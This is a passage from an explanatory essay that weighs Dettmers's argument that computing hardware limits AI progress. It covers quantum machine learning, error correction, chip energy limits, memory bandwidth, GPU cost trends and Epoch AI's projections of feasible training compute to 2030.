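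Many proposals therefore assume a quantum random-access memory, or QRAM, which would let a quantum computer look up many stored items in superposition. Spiropulu and Neven describe an algorithm that would use one to train certain neural networks. With n training examples and about n weights, each classical pass through the data takes about n² operations. The quantum method would take n operations to fill the memory and then only about log n per pass. With a trillion examples, filling the memory and making one pass would take about 10¹² operations, compared with 10²⁴ for a classical pass. Nobody yet knows how to build such a memory with error correction using reasonable resources. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026) adds that the classical processors needed to keep a QRAM working could often solve the original problem themselves.

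Some promised speed-ups disappeared when researchers gave classical algorithms equally convenient access to the data. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Aaronson suggested that his student Ewin Tang, then an undergraduate, prove that no classical algorithm could match it. In 2018 she instead found one that came close. The quantum algorithm relied on a data structure that makes it easy to prepare a superposition of customers' ratings. Tang noticed that the same structure lets a classical computer pick ratings at random, with larger ones more likely. If customers' tastes follow a few broad patterns, a small sample chosen this way is enough to make good recommendations.

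Tang and others soon found similar replacements for several other quantum machine-learning algorithms. These replacements work only for data with a few dominant patterns, and even then a smaller quantum speed-up may remain. They don't affect the quantum speed-ups for factoring or simulating molecules.

Another approach is to train a quantum circuit like a neural network, by adjusting its gates to reduce the error. Training requires measuring the slope, which is how much the error changes when a gate is adjusted slightly. In 2018 Jarrod McClean and colleagues showed that in large random circuits these slopes shrink exponentially as the number of qubits grows. Measuring a slope half as steep takes four times as many runs of the circuit. If the slope halves with every two extra qubits, measuring one slope in a 50-qubit circuit takes about 10¹⁵ runs. Designers can avoid the problem by using more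 restricted circuits, but Marco Cerezo and colleagues argued in 2023 that classical computers can often simulate those.

Quantum models have not outperformed classical ones in direct comparisons so far. In 2024 Joseph Bowles, Shahnawaz Ahmed and Maria Schuld tested 12 popular quantum models against standard classical models on 160 small two-category data sets. The classical models did better overall. Removing entanglement from the quantum models often left them just as accurate, which suggests that their specifically quantum features contributed little. These tests covered only small models that a classical computer can simulate. Spiropulu and Neven reply that classical neural networks also proved themselves by trial and error, and that the real test must wait for larger quantum computers. They accept that nobody yet knows whether the theoretical advantages matter in practice.

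### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers have a proven advantage when the data are quantum states. A classical learner has to measure each state separately, which destroys most of the information in it. A quantum computer can store several copies and measure them together. In 2022 Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that for some tasks this exponentially reduces the number of examples needed, and they demonstrated the effect on one of Google's noisy processors. A better classical algorithm can't close this gap, because the information is lost before the algorithm runs. The result matters for physics experiments with quantum sensors, but it has little bearing on whether machines can match people, who learn from classical data such as sights, sounds and text.

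Zhao, Neven and colleagues have since proved that quantum computers also have a memory advantage on classical data. In their method, a quantum computer reads one data point at a time, uses it to rotate part of a quantum state by a tiny angle, and then discards it. The rotations add up to a compact record of the data set, which the machine can use to sort items into categories or find the main pattern. For data of size N, the quantum computer needs memory that grows only as a power of the logarithm of N, while a classical machine needs nearly N. In simulations with film reviews and measurements of gene activity, the quantum method needed fewer than 60 logical qubits and used ten thousand to a million times less memory than the classical methods they tested.

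This proof doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about hard problems, which is rare in the field. But the quantum computer still has to read about N data points. Zhao and colleagues point out that a classical computer with enough memory to hold the data takes about as long in theory and may be faster in practice. Ten trillion tokens at two bytes each take up 20 terabytes, which fit on a few hard disks, so language models aren't limited by a shortage of memory for the data. The method looks more useful for experiments that produce data too fast to store.

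### Quantum AI and human-level AI

Caltech physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's Quantum AI laboratory, argue in their essay that AI with access to quantum hardware will have abilities that AI on classical hardware alone cannot have. They predict that by AI's hundredth anniversary, in the 2050s, it will have become "Quantum AI".

Their best-supported examples come from science, where an AI system can only be as accurate as its training data. Models that predict how molecules behave learn partly from classical calculations, which become unreliable when electrons interact strongly. A quantum computer could supply better data. It could also simulate the plasma in a fusion reactor. They estimate that one second of experimental data on that plasma would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. They add that Google's Willow processor has already outperformed classical supercomputers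 on a calculation that helps work out molecular structure from magnetic measurements.

Their case is weaker for optimisation. They cite only a quadratic reduction in steps for many such problems, and Neven co-wrote the paper with Babbush and colleagues that found quadratic speed-ups impractical on early quantum computers. Their table of algorithms lists larger gains as established only for very specific optimisation problems. They also find it plausible that a quantum AI would one day beat a classical one at chess or Go. Classical programs already beat every human player at both games, so a win would show only that quantum computers had improved on classical ones.

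Spiropulu and Neven's scientific examples could all be right even if classical computers came to outperform people at everything people do. No person can factor a 2,048-bit number or calculate the motion of electrons in a plasma, so a machine doesn't need these abilities to match people. A classical AI system could also send such problems to a quantum computer over a network, as a chemist would. To show that human-level AI needs quantum hardware, someone would have to find an ordinary human ability that involves a problem with a large quantum speed-up, and Spiropulu and Neven don't name one. They suggest that quantum processes may produce consciousness and free will, but this claim is about experience rather than competence and depends on the speculative theories of the brain described earlier.

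Peter Chapman, then chief executive of the quantum computer maker IonQ, came closer to the stronger claim in 2020. The Quantum Insider's *IonQ CEO* quotes him as saying "it's likely Strong AI isn't classical, it's quantum mechanical as well". By strong AI he meant a machine that learns and understands as people do. He argued that the brain is an electrochemical computer, and that classical machines could not simulate the chemistry inside its neurons even after another million years of Moore's law.

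This argument works only if a machine has to simulate that chemistry to do what people do. When asked whether quantum computers would help with machine learning, Chapman said he didn't know.

### Neven's law and the machines so far

Dettmers's forecast that quantum computers would overtake classical ones between 2035 and 2037 relied on Neven's law. According to Quanta's *A New Law to Describe Quantum Computing's Rise?* (2019), in December 2018 Google's researchers could use a laptop to reproduce a calculation by their best quantum chip. In January, they needed a powerful desktop computer to do this for an improved chip, and by February they needed Google's server network. Neven concluded from this that quantum computers were gaining on classical ones at a doubly exponential rate.

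His reasoning, as Aaronson puts it in *Quanta of Solace*, is that the number of qubits grows exponentially with time, so the difficulty of simulating the best quantum computer on a fixed classical one grows doubly exponentially. For example, if chips went from 4 to 8 to 16 qubits, the number of amplitudes to track would go from 16 to 256 to 65,536.

The law therefore measures how hard it is for a classical computer to imitate a quantum one, not how fast a quantum computer solves other problems. An extra qubit doubles the number of amplitudes but doesn't make the computer twice as fast at multiplication, search or training a neural network. Dettmers wrongly treats the law as a measure of general computing power in forecasting that quantum computers would be more powerful than all earlier classical ones.

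Even on its own terms, the law has not held up well. Google's Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits in 2019, and its Willow chip, announced in late 2024, has 105, so the count roughly doubled in five years. Other companies passed 1,000 qubits in 2023, but larger machines also produced more errors. Classical methods improved too, as the computer scientist Andrew Childs had warned in the Quanta article. Google estimated that Sycamore's best-known calculation would take a supercomputer 10,000 years, but in 2022 Feng Pan and colleagues completed the same task in about 15 hours with 512 GPUs.

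A better measure is the longest calculation a machine can finish before errors ruin it. In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) ran random programs of different sizes on four leading machines and recorded the largest each could complete with enough accuracy. Quantinuum's Helios, which uses electrically charged atoms as qubits, completed 1,504 operations on 16 of its 98 qubits. Willow completed 216 and an IBM machine 204, each on 6 qubits, although Willow worked tens of thousands of times faster than Helios.

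Proctor and colleagues used older test data to estimate that this score has doubled every 1.4 years at Quantinuum and every 2.1 years at IBM since 2018. This is ordinary exponential growth, about as fast as Moore's law. Factoring a 2,048-bit number would require a score of about 2.5 × 10⁸, roughly five orders of magnitude more than Helios achieved. At the observed rates, machines would reach that score between 2050 and 2070. Proctor and colleagues expect growth to level off before then unless engineers use error correction, because a machine that fails on one operation in a thousand can complete only about 500 operations.

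### Error correction

Error correction works by repeatedly checking a logical qubit's physical qubits for signs of damage. Adding physical qubits also adds more parts that can fail, so it helps only if each one fails less often than some threshold rate. Below the threshold, the logical error rate follows the formula

p_L ∝ (p / p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate, p_th is the threshold and d is the distance of the code. A code of distance 3 can correct any single error, distance 5 any two, and distance 7 any three. Each such increase divides the logical error rate by the same factor, p_th/p.

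Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, measured the error rate per round of checking on Helios. It was 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7, about a twelvefold improvement per step. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* gives the comparable figure for Willow as 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. The distance-7 result for Helios is uncertain because it rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs.

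These results bear on Dettmers's 2020 claim that quantum computers would be useless for AI if error correction scaled exponentially. The three codes store a logical qubit in 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits, and this number grows with the square of the distance. If the twelvefold improvement continued to distance 21, the error rate would fall to about 10⁻¹³, some 36 million times lower than at distance 7, while the number of qubits would rise ninefold, to 331. That would be far better than exponential scaling. Quantinuum similarly projects that about 30,000 physical qubits would provide 100 logical qubits with an error rate of one in a trillion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026).

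But storing information is easier than computing with it. When Lavasani and colleagues performed operations on two logical qubits at distance 5, errors occurred about 7 times in 100,000. Helios was too small for them to try this at distance 7. They also used only Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate efficiently. A useful quantum computer needs other gates too, and protecting those from errors takes far more resources. When Proctor and colleagues included them in a simple error-corrected version of Helios, it completed only 40 operations, compared with 1,504 without error correction. They chose their code for simplicity, so a better one should allow more operations.

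The number of logical qubits has grown slowly too. Researchers at Harvard and the company QuEra reported 48 in 2023 (Ferra.ru, *Квантовый компьютер установил рекорд по количеству «логических квантовых битов»*). In July 2026, IBM (2026) announced a 15-minute calculation with 70, which it considers beyond the practical reach of classical methods. The two numbers are hard to compare because the codes differ. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026), the paper behind IBM's announcement, describes a method that detects errors and discards the affected runs. This works for short calculations, but in a long one nearly every run would contain an error. The task, producing random samples from a complicated quantum state, was chosen because it is hard for classical computers.

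Companies expect much larger machines within a few years. Quantinuum (2026) plans a fully error-corrected computer, Apollo, by 2029. IBM announced in 2025 that it would build a machine with 200 logical qubits, able to run 100 million operations, by 2029. Unofficial notes on a talk by Neven, *The power of quantum computers grows at a double exponential rate*, describe a Google plan for a million physical qubits in six milestones, two of which Google had reached. For comparison, Proctor and colleagues estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take 1,399 logical qubits and 700 million Toffoli gates.

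Better algorithms may also let smaller quantum computers do useful calculations. In October 2026, according to Lupa.cz's *Anthropic navrhuje kvantové obvody, rekordní opravy kvantových chyb, korekce v reálném čase*, researchers from Harvard, Anthropic and QuEra had language models, which run on classical computers, redesign quantum programs for eight tasks. The new designs cut the combined requirement for qubits and running time by factors of about 4 to more than 9,100.

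## How far chips can still improve

Dettmers argues that processors are close to their physical limits. The most basic limit is the minimum heat any ordinary computer must give off. Today's chips give off hundreds of millions of times more, but better transistors can close only a small part of that gap, and chips also lose time and energy moving data.

### The heat of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit puts it into a known state, whatever its state was before. The information about the earlier state can't simply vanish, so it passes into the random motion of nearby atoms, which is heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the minimum amount:

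E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Ordinary chips erase bits constantly. An AND gate, for example, turns two bits into one and gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. After an output of 0, nobody can tell which of three possible pairs of inputs went in.

The H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022, draws 700 watts and does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit FLOP/s. It therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP, about 240 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

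Most of this difference is unavoidable in a chip made of transistors. A transistor that held a bit with the minimum energy would often flip by accident, because heat jostles its electrons. Each FLOP also requires many transistors to switch, and each switch has to charge the wire that carries its result.

### The limit for transistors

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how efficient ordinary digital chips could become. They added the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

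E = (Q × N) + (C × L × V² × N)

Here E is the energy per FLOP, N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the energy of one switch. Each switch charges one wire of average length L, at voltage V. C is the wire's capacitance per metre, which is the charge each metre stores per volt.

They based N on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at a time, so N is at least 30. They allowed up to 3,000 because real chips also need control circuits. They assumed Q is at least ten times Landauer's minimum, so that the transistors are reliable. The wiring per transistor, now about 240 nanometres long, could shrink to between 190 and 12.5 nanometres. The voltage, now about 0.7 volts, could fall to between 0.6 and 0.1. At much lower voltages, "on" and "off" are hard to distinguish. At the theoretical minimum of 0.036 volts,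 a transistor would carry only about four times as much current when on as when off.

Ho and colleagues then drew random combinations of values from these ranges many times. The central result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They assumed that a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy, because the size of a multiplication circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. The limit is then 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. Transistors can therefore gain a little over two of the eight orders of magnitude between the H100 and Landauer's minimum. The uncertainty is large, and one standard deviation in either direction changes the possible improvement to 40 times or 1,000 times.

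The comparison needs no conversion between number formats for Jalapeño, a newer inference chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom. It does up to 13.4 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second at 700 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). That is 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves room for about a 250-fold improvement.

Physics may permit these gains, but manufacturers don't yet know how to achieve them. The capacitance of chip wiring has barely changed in 15 years, yet Ho and colleagues allow for up to a tenfold fall. They also cite the industry's 2022 roadmap, in which the spacing of transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, enough to fit about 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area. Dettmers's pessimism about miniaturisation is therefore close to the industry's own forecast.

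Better designs could save energy without smaller transistors. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve such operations, that third is roughly ten times as many as the multiplication itself needs. Some of the rest control the chip or store data, so removing them all would make the chip less flexible.

### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

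According to Ho and colleagues, a 16-bit operation on current chips takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Sending a single bit across the chip takes 0.6 picojoules, and reading one from main memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, roughly the energy of 500 operations.

To send a bit, a chip has to charge the whole wire, so the energy needed grows with the wire's length. The delay can grow with the square of the length, because a longer wire has more capacitance and more resistance. Designers place amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay roughly proportional to length. A flat memory that holds four times as many bits is twice as wide and needs longer wires, which is why a processor's larger caches are slower. Dettmers writes that memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area.

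This matters most when a language model produces text, because in the simplest design the chip has to read every parameter for each token. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The H100's memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. At that rate, reading the model once takes 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.14 milliseconds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

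A company can reduce this waste by serving many users at once. The chip then reads each parameter once and uses it for every user. With 100 users, the arithmetic would take 14 of the 21 milliseconds. But the chip must also store and read data about each user's conversation, and long conversations soon fill its memory.

Nvidia's H200 shows how much memory matters. It has the same processor as the H100 but more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* cites Nvidia's figures, which put the H200's output at up to 1.9 times as many tokens as the H100's with a 70-billion-parameter model. That gain exceeds the increase in bandwidth, probably because the larger memory also lets the chip serve more users at once.

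For years, memory improved more slowly than arithmetic. *Trends in machine learning hardware*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a doubling time of 2.3 years for arithmetic speed and 4.1 years for memory bandwidth. At those rates, arithmetic gets 20 times faster in a decade and memory only about five times. Recent chips have done better. Jalapeño has a bandwidth of 15.4 terabytes per second, 4.6 times that of the H100 from four years earlier. OpenAI divided the chip into 64 slices, each with its own share of the memory, to keep data close to the circuits that use them. Latency, the wait before data start to arrive, is harder to improve. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* report that it hasn't improved at all from one GPU generation to the next.

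Engineers can shorten wires by stacking chips, but heat limits this. The H100's processor has an area of 8.1 square centimetres, so its 700 watts amount to about 86 watts per square centimetre, ignoring the memory's share. Ten such layers would produce ten times as much heat but have almost the same outer surface to lose it through, and the middle layers would be the hardest to cool. Manufacturers do stack memory chips, which use relatively little power. But memory stores bits as tiny electrical charges that leak away faster when it gets hot, so manufacturers usually put the stacks beside the processor rather than on top of it. The brain can pack its parts in three dimensions because it uses only 20 watts.

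### Whether GPUs peaked in 2018

Dettmers says manufacturers can add some features only once, including the tensor core, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. It multiplies blocks of numbers with one instruction, so the chip does less control work for each multiplication. Once chips do nearly all their arithmetic in blocks, there is little control work left to remove.

Shorter numbers are another example. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. But a 16-bit number can have 65,536 values, an 8-bit number 256 and a 4-bit number only 16, and two more halvings would leave a single bit. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) largely agrees with Dettmers on this point, finding that by 2025 developers had captured most of the easy gains from shorter numbers.

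Chips must be compared at equal precision to test his claim that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations with half as many bits counts as no faster. The table shows the resulting performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price.

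| Nvidia chip | Year introduced | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 0.65 |
| H100, at its 2023 price | 2022 | 0.82 |
| H100, at its 2025 price | 2022 | 1.00 |
| GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 |
| GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 |

GPUs have kept improving since 2018, so the claim that they peaked that year is wrong if taken literally. The GB300 offers 3.6 times as much performance per dollar as the A100, which came out in 2020 and already had tensor cores. But progress has slowed. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which had no tensor cores. Performance per dollar therefore rose about tenfold in the four years from the P100 to the A100, but only 3.6-fold in the next five.

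Even this measure doesn't fully remove the effect of shorter numbers. Jalapeño does about four times as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones, so it would score twice as high at 4 bits. The step from the GB200 to the GB300 may include a similar effect, since Nvidia raised the 4-bit speed considerably. Prices also include profits. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88, partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners rather than a market price that includes a margin like Nvidia's. Competition could reduce these profits and make computing cheaper even if chips stopped improving.

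Energy efficiency has also kept rising since 2018. For 16-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years, while its other estimates range up to three. The newest evidence suggests slower progress at equal precision. Jalapeño does 3.4 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, compared with about 2 × 10¹⁵ for the H100 at the same power, an improvement of 1.7 times in four years. If Jalapeño uses 4-bit numbers, for which the H100 has no special circuits, the improvement is almost sevenfold. One chip can't establish a trend, and OpenAI designed this one for fast inference rather than the highest peak speed. Still, Dettmers would expect this pattern, in which most of the extra arithmetic speed comes from shorter numbers.

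Peak arithmetic speed can also understate how useful a chip has become. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work with stored contexts of 262,000 tokens. By this measure, one GB300 can do eight times as much work as an H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's results.

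The index is calculated from specifications, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. Part of the eightfold gain also comes from using numbers with fewer bits, and manufacturers can't keep shortening them. Epoch AI expects a gain of about 2.2 times from the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200. Progress would then continue, but more slowly than in the last step.

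### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip, answered Dettmers in December 2025. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, leading training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often reach only about 20 percent utilization, and inference often reaches less than 10 percent. Fu also expects gains from training with 4-bit numbers.

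Perfect utilization would make training five times faster, but real programs always lose some time to moving data and waiting. Reaching 50 percent would make it 2.5 times faster. For inference, low utilization may not mean that the software is bad. In the 70-billion-parameter example, the arithmetic circuits are idle because the memory is already working at full speed. Dettmers considers arithmetic capacity useless if memory can't supply it with numbers fast enough, whereas Fu sees the unused capacity as room for improvement.

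Better software can use some of the idle circuits. SemiAnalysis describes a program called TileRT that combines all the steps of producing a token, so that the chip can read memory, calculate and communicate at the same time. On one server of B200 chips, it generated up to 500 tokens per second for each user with a 744-billion-parameter model, roughly a threefold speed-up. Better models also help. A Stanford study summarised by Snorkel AI found that, for models small enough to run on personal computers, accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with hardware contributing a factor of 1.7 and the models a factor of 3.1.

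Fu adds that the models people were using in late 2025 were trained on older hardware, so their quality didn't yet reflect the newest chips. Epoch AI's data support this, with a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it. Developers have since started using some of the newer hardware. By mid-2026, the Blackwell family, which includes the GB200 and GB300, made up about half of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold. Because of this delay, developers can keep improving models for a few years using chips that already exist, but the delay doesn't affect where chips stop improving.

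### How much room each estimate leaves

Fu's figures imply that about one order of magnitude of improvement is still possible without any chip beyond the Blackwell generation. Raising training utilization from 20 to 50 percent gives a factor of 2.5, and using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers gives about 2. Moving from the H100 to the GB200 gives another factor of 1.8 for the same money. Together these give a factor of 9, or 18 with perfect utilization. In his 2025 essay, Dettmers expects almost no further gains from better GPUs and a year or two of gains from connecting them more efficiently. His 2020 ceiling of two orders of magnitude also included gains from larger clusters.

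Under Ho and colleagues' limit, chips could still become about 200 times more energy efficient (2.3 orders of magnitude, give or take 0.7), and better utilization would add to that. If efficiency kept doubling every two to three years, the 200-fold improvement would take roughly 15 to 23 years. That pace isn't guaranteed, and the roadmap for transistor sizes suggests a slower one.

Whether these gains matter depends on how much computing the brain does. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match it, as Carlsmith estimates, one H100 at peak speed could do so for 7 cents of electricity an hour, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If matching the brain takes Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, the H100s needed would draw 700 megawatts. A 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency would reduce this to 3.5 megawatts, but the electricity would still cost $350 an hour, far more than most people earn.

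Chip progress could decide the question only if the true requirement lies between these estimates. If it is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for example, a thousand H100s would use $70 of electricity an hour, and a 200-fold improvement in energy efficiency would cut that to 35 cents. The chips cost more to buy than to run. Ho and colleagues calculated that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the chip's price in 2023. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore greatly lower the total cost before energy became the main expense.

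### Other kinds of chip

Ho and colleagues' limit applies only to conventional digital chips. Several other designs could get around parts of it without using quantum computation.

Analog chips can do arithmetic inside the memory. They store each weight as the conductance of a small component, which is how easily current passes through it. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through each component equals the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many components add up where their wires meet. The chip can therefore multiply and add without fetching the weights. But electrical noise and small differences between components cause errors, and converting the results back into digital form takes energy.

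Optical chips send data as light, so they don't have to charge a long wire for every bit. Data centres already use light to connect machines. Using it for all of a neural network's calculations is harder, because beams of light normally pass through each other without interacting. Designers often have to convert the signals to electricity for steps where one signal controls another.

Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips place memory next to many simple processors that communicate by spikes. A processor uses little energy while idle, so these chips save the most energy when few processors are active. Today's leading models instead multiply large tables of numbers in which most entries matter, and GPUs do this very well.

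Reversible computing avoids Landauer's minimum by not erasing information. Its circuits keep enough information to run each step backwards and recover most of the energy they used. They waste little energy only if they switch slowly, so a reversible computer needs more circuits to do the same work in the same time. Ho and colleagues excluded this approach because it is very hard to build into digital chips.

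Leading AI products still run on GPUs and similar digital processors, so none of these alternatives has yet shown that it can replace them. Still, their possibility weakens Dettmers's 2020 view that quantum computing was the only real way past the limits of classical machines. An analog computer that stores continuous values in memory doesn't meet the definition of a classical computer, but it doesn't need qubits either.

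## How much computing can be built and powered

Even if chips stopped improving, developers could train larger models by buying more chips and running them for longer, which is how much of the growth so far has happened. According to Epoch AI, the speed of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5-fold a year, while their power use and hardware cost have doubled every year. Without better chips, the same growth in spending would still have roughly doubled their speed each year. Training compute has grown even faster, 4.1-fold a year since 2010 according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), partly because developers have also trained for longer.

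Dettmers thinks this growth is almost over, because larger clusters lose efficiency and costs rise exponentially. Whether he is right depends on how many chips manufacturers can make, how much electricity developers can get, and how many chips can work together on one model.

### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI concluded that such a run would probably be feasible. It estimated the largest possible run separately for each of four constraints:

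| Constraint | Largest run feasible by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Electricity, one campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity, several sites across the United States | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the cluster | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, followed by chips. The range for data is the widest because nobody knows how useful images, video and machine-written text will be. Most of the ranges begin below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so the projection could fail even if all of them are right. The projection also covers only what is technically feasible. Epoch AI estimated that the necessary cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

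### The electricity ceiling

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s. Each H100 needs up to about 1,700 watts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the whole cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected the power needed to grow by 24 times less than that, because chips would become four times as efficient, using 8-bit numbers would double the efficiency again, and the run would last three times as long. The run would therefore need roughly 6 gigawatts.

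Only the factor of four depends on better chips, since the H100 can already calculate with 8-bit numbers. Without that factor, the run would need about 22 gigawatts. The United States produced an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023.

Epoch AI estimated from existing deals and plans that one campus could get 1 to 5 gigawatts of power. Amazon had a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and OpenAI and Microsoft were reportedly planning a site that could grow to 5 gigawatts. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest American utility, thought that a 5-gigawatt site would be hard to find but that 1-gigawatt sites existed.

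A company can also spread a training run over several sites. American data centres of all kinds had a capacity of about 40 gigawatts in 2024. If this grew by 15 percent a year, it would reach about 90 gigawatts by 2030. Other uses, such as web services, would take 60 of those. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI varied these assumptions and got a range of 2 to 45 gigawatts.

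These figures assume supply grows only as fast as utilities and analysts forecast. A developer that ordered new power stations three to five years ahead could get more power.

### The chip ceiling

Manufacturers join an AI chip's processor to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacked beside it through a process called advanced packaging. In 2024, Epoch AI considered memory and packaging the steps that most limited production. Processors were easier to get, since the 2 million H100s expected that year needed only about 5 percent of Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for that type of chip.

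TSMC was expanding its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to a planned 35,000 a month at the end of 2024. Makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold nearly everything they could produce until 2026, and they increased output partly by cutting production of ordinary memory. Epoch AI projected from such plans that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year.

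It then estimated how much of the total one training run could use. A single developer might own 10 to 40 percent of the world's AI chips, use 80 percent of its share for training, and keep a run going for two to nine months. The median estimate was the equivalent of 100 million H100s, enough for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 20 million H100s. If TSMC used all its most advanced production lines for AI chips, the ceiling would rise to between 10³⁰ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, but those lines would have no capacity left for Apple and other customers.

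### The latency wall

The limit from delays, which Epoch AI calls the "latency wall", is the closest match to Dettmers's claim that clusters have a maximum useful size.

Developers split training data into batches. Chips can process the examples in one batch at the same time, but they must combine the results and update the parameters before starting the next batch. The computation for each batch goes through the model's layers one after another, first forwards and then backwards. Extra chips can speed up the arithmetic in each layer, but they can't eliminate the time it takes to start a calculation or send the result to other chips.

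Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of how to adjust the parameters, and more examples make the estimate more accurate. Once it is accurate enough, doubling the batch doubles the work per step while hardly reducing the number of steps. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. Beyond that size, developers who want to use more data have to process more batches in sequence.

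In Epoch AI's simplest case, groups of eight linked GPUs work on each layer together. Starting a multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds on an A100, and exchanging the results takes another 9.2. Each layer needs four multiplications in the forward pass and the equivalent of four in the backward pass, so a batch takes at least 110 microseconds per layer. With batches of 60 million tokens and a limit of nine months, the largest possible model would have about 700 trillion parameters, and training it would take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would consist of about 230 million consecutive batches, each lasting about a tenth of a second.

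In practice, a model this large would need many more than eight GPUs per layer, and messages between servers take longer than messages within one. For a cluster of 300 million H100s, Epoch AI calculated a delay of 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit would rise again if larger models could use larger batches without loss, as some researchers suspect. The range in the table allows for these uncertainties.

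Dettmers is therefore right that clusters have a maximum useful size. For a given network, batch size and deadline, adding chips eventually stops making larger runs possible. But even the lower end of Epoch AI's range is 15 times the size of the run projected for 2030 and 6,000 times the size of the largest run with a published estimate, xAI's Grok 4. The calculation covers only delays, so other losses, such as time spent replacing broken chips, could lower the practical limit.

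Past growth also suggests that Dettmers set his limit too low in 2020. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the Electric Power Research Institute with Epoch AI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or more than a thousandfold in five years. If his "two orders of magnitude" referred to training compute, developers have already exceeded it, though they haven't reached the ten-thousandfold increase allowed by the most generous reading of his comment.

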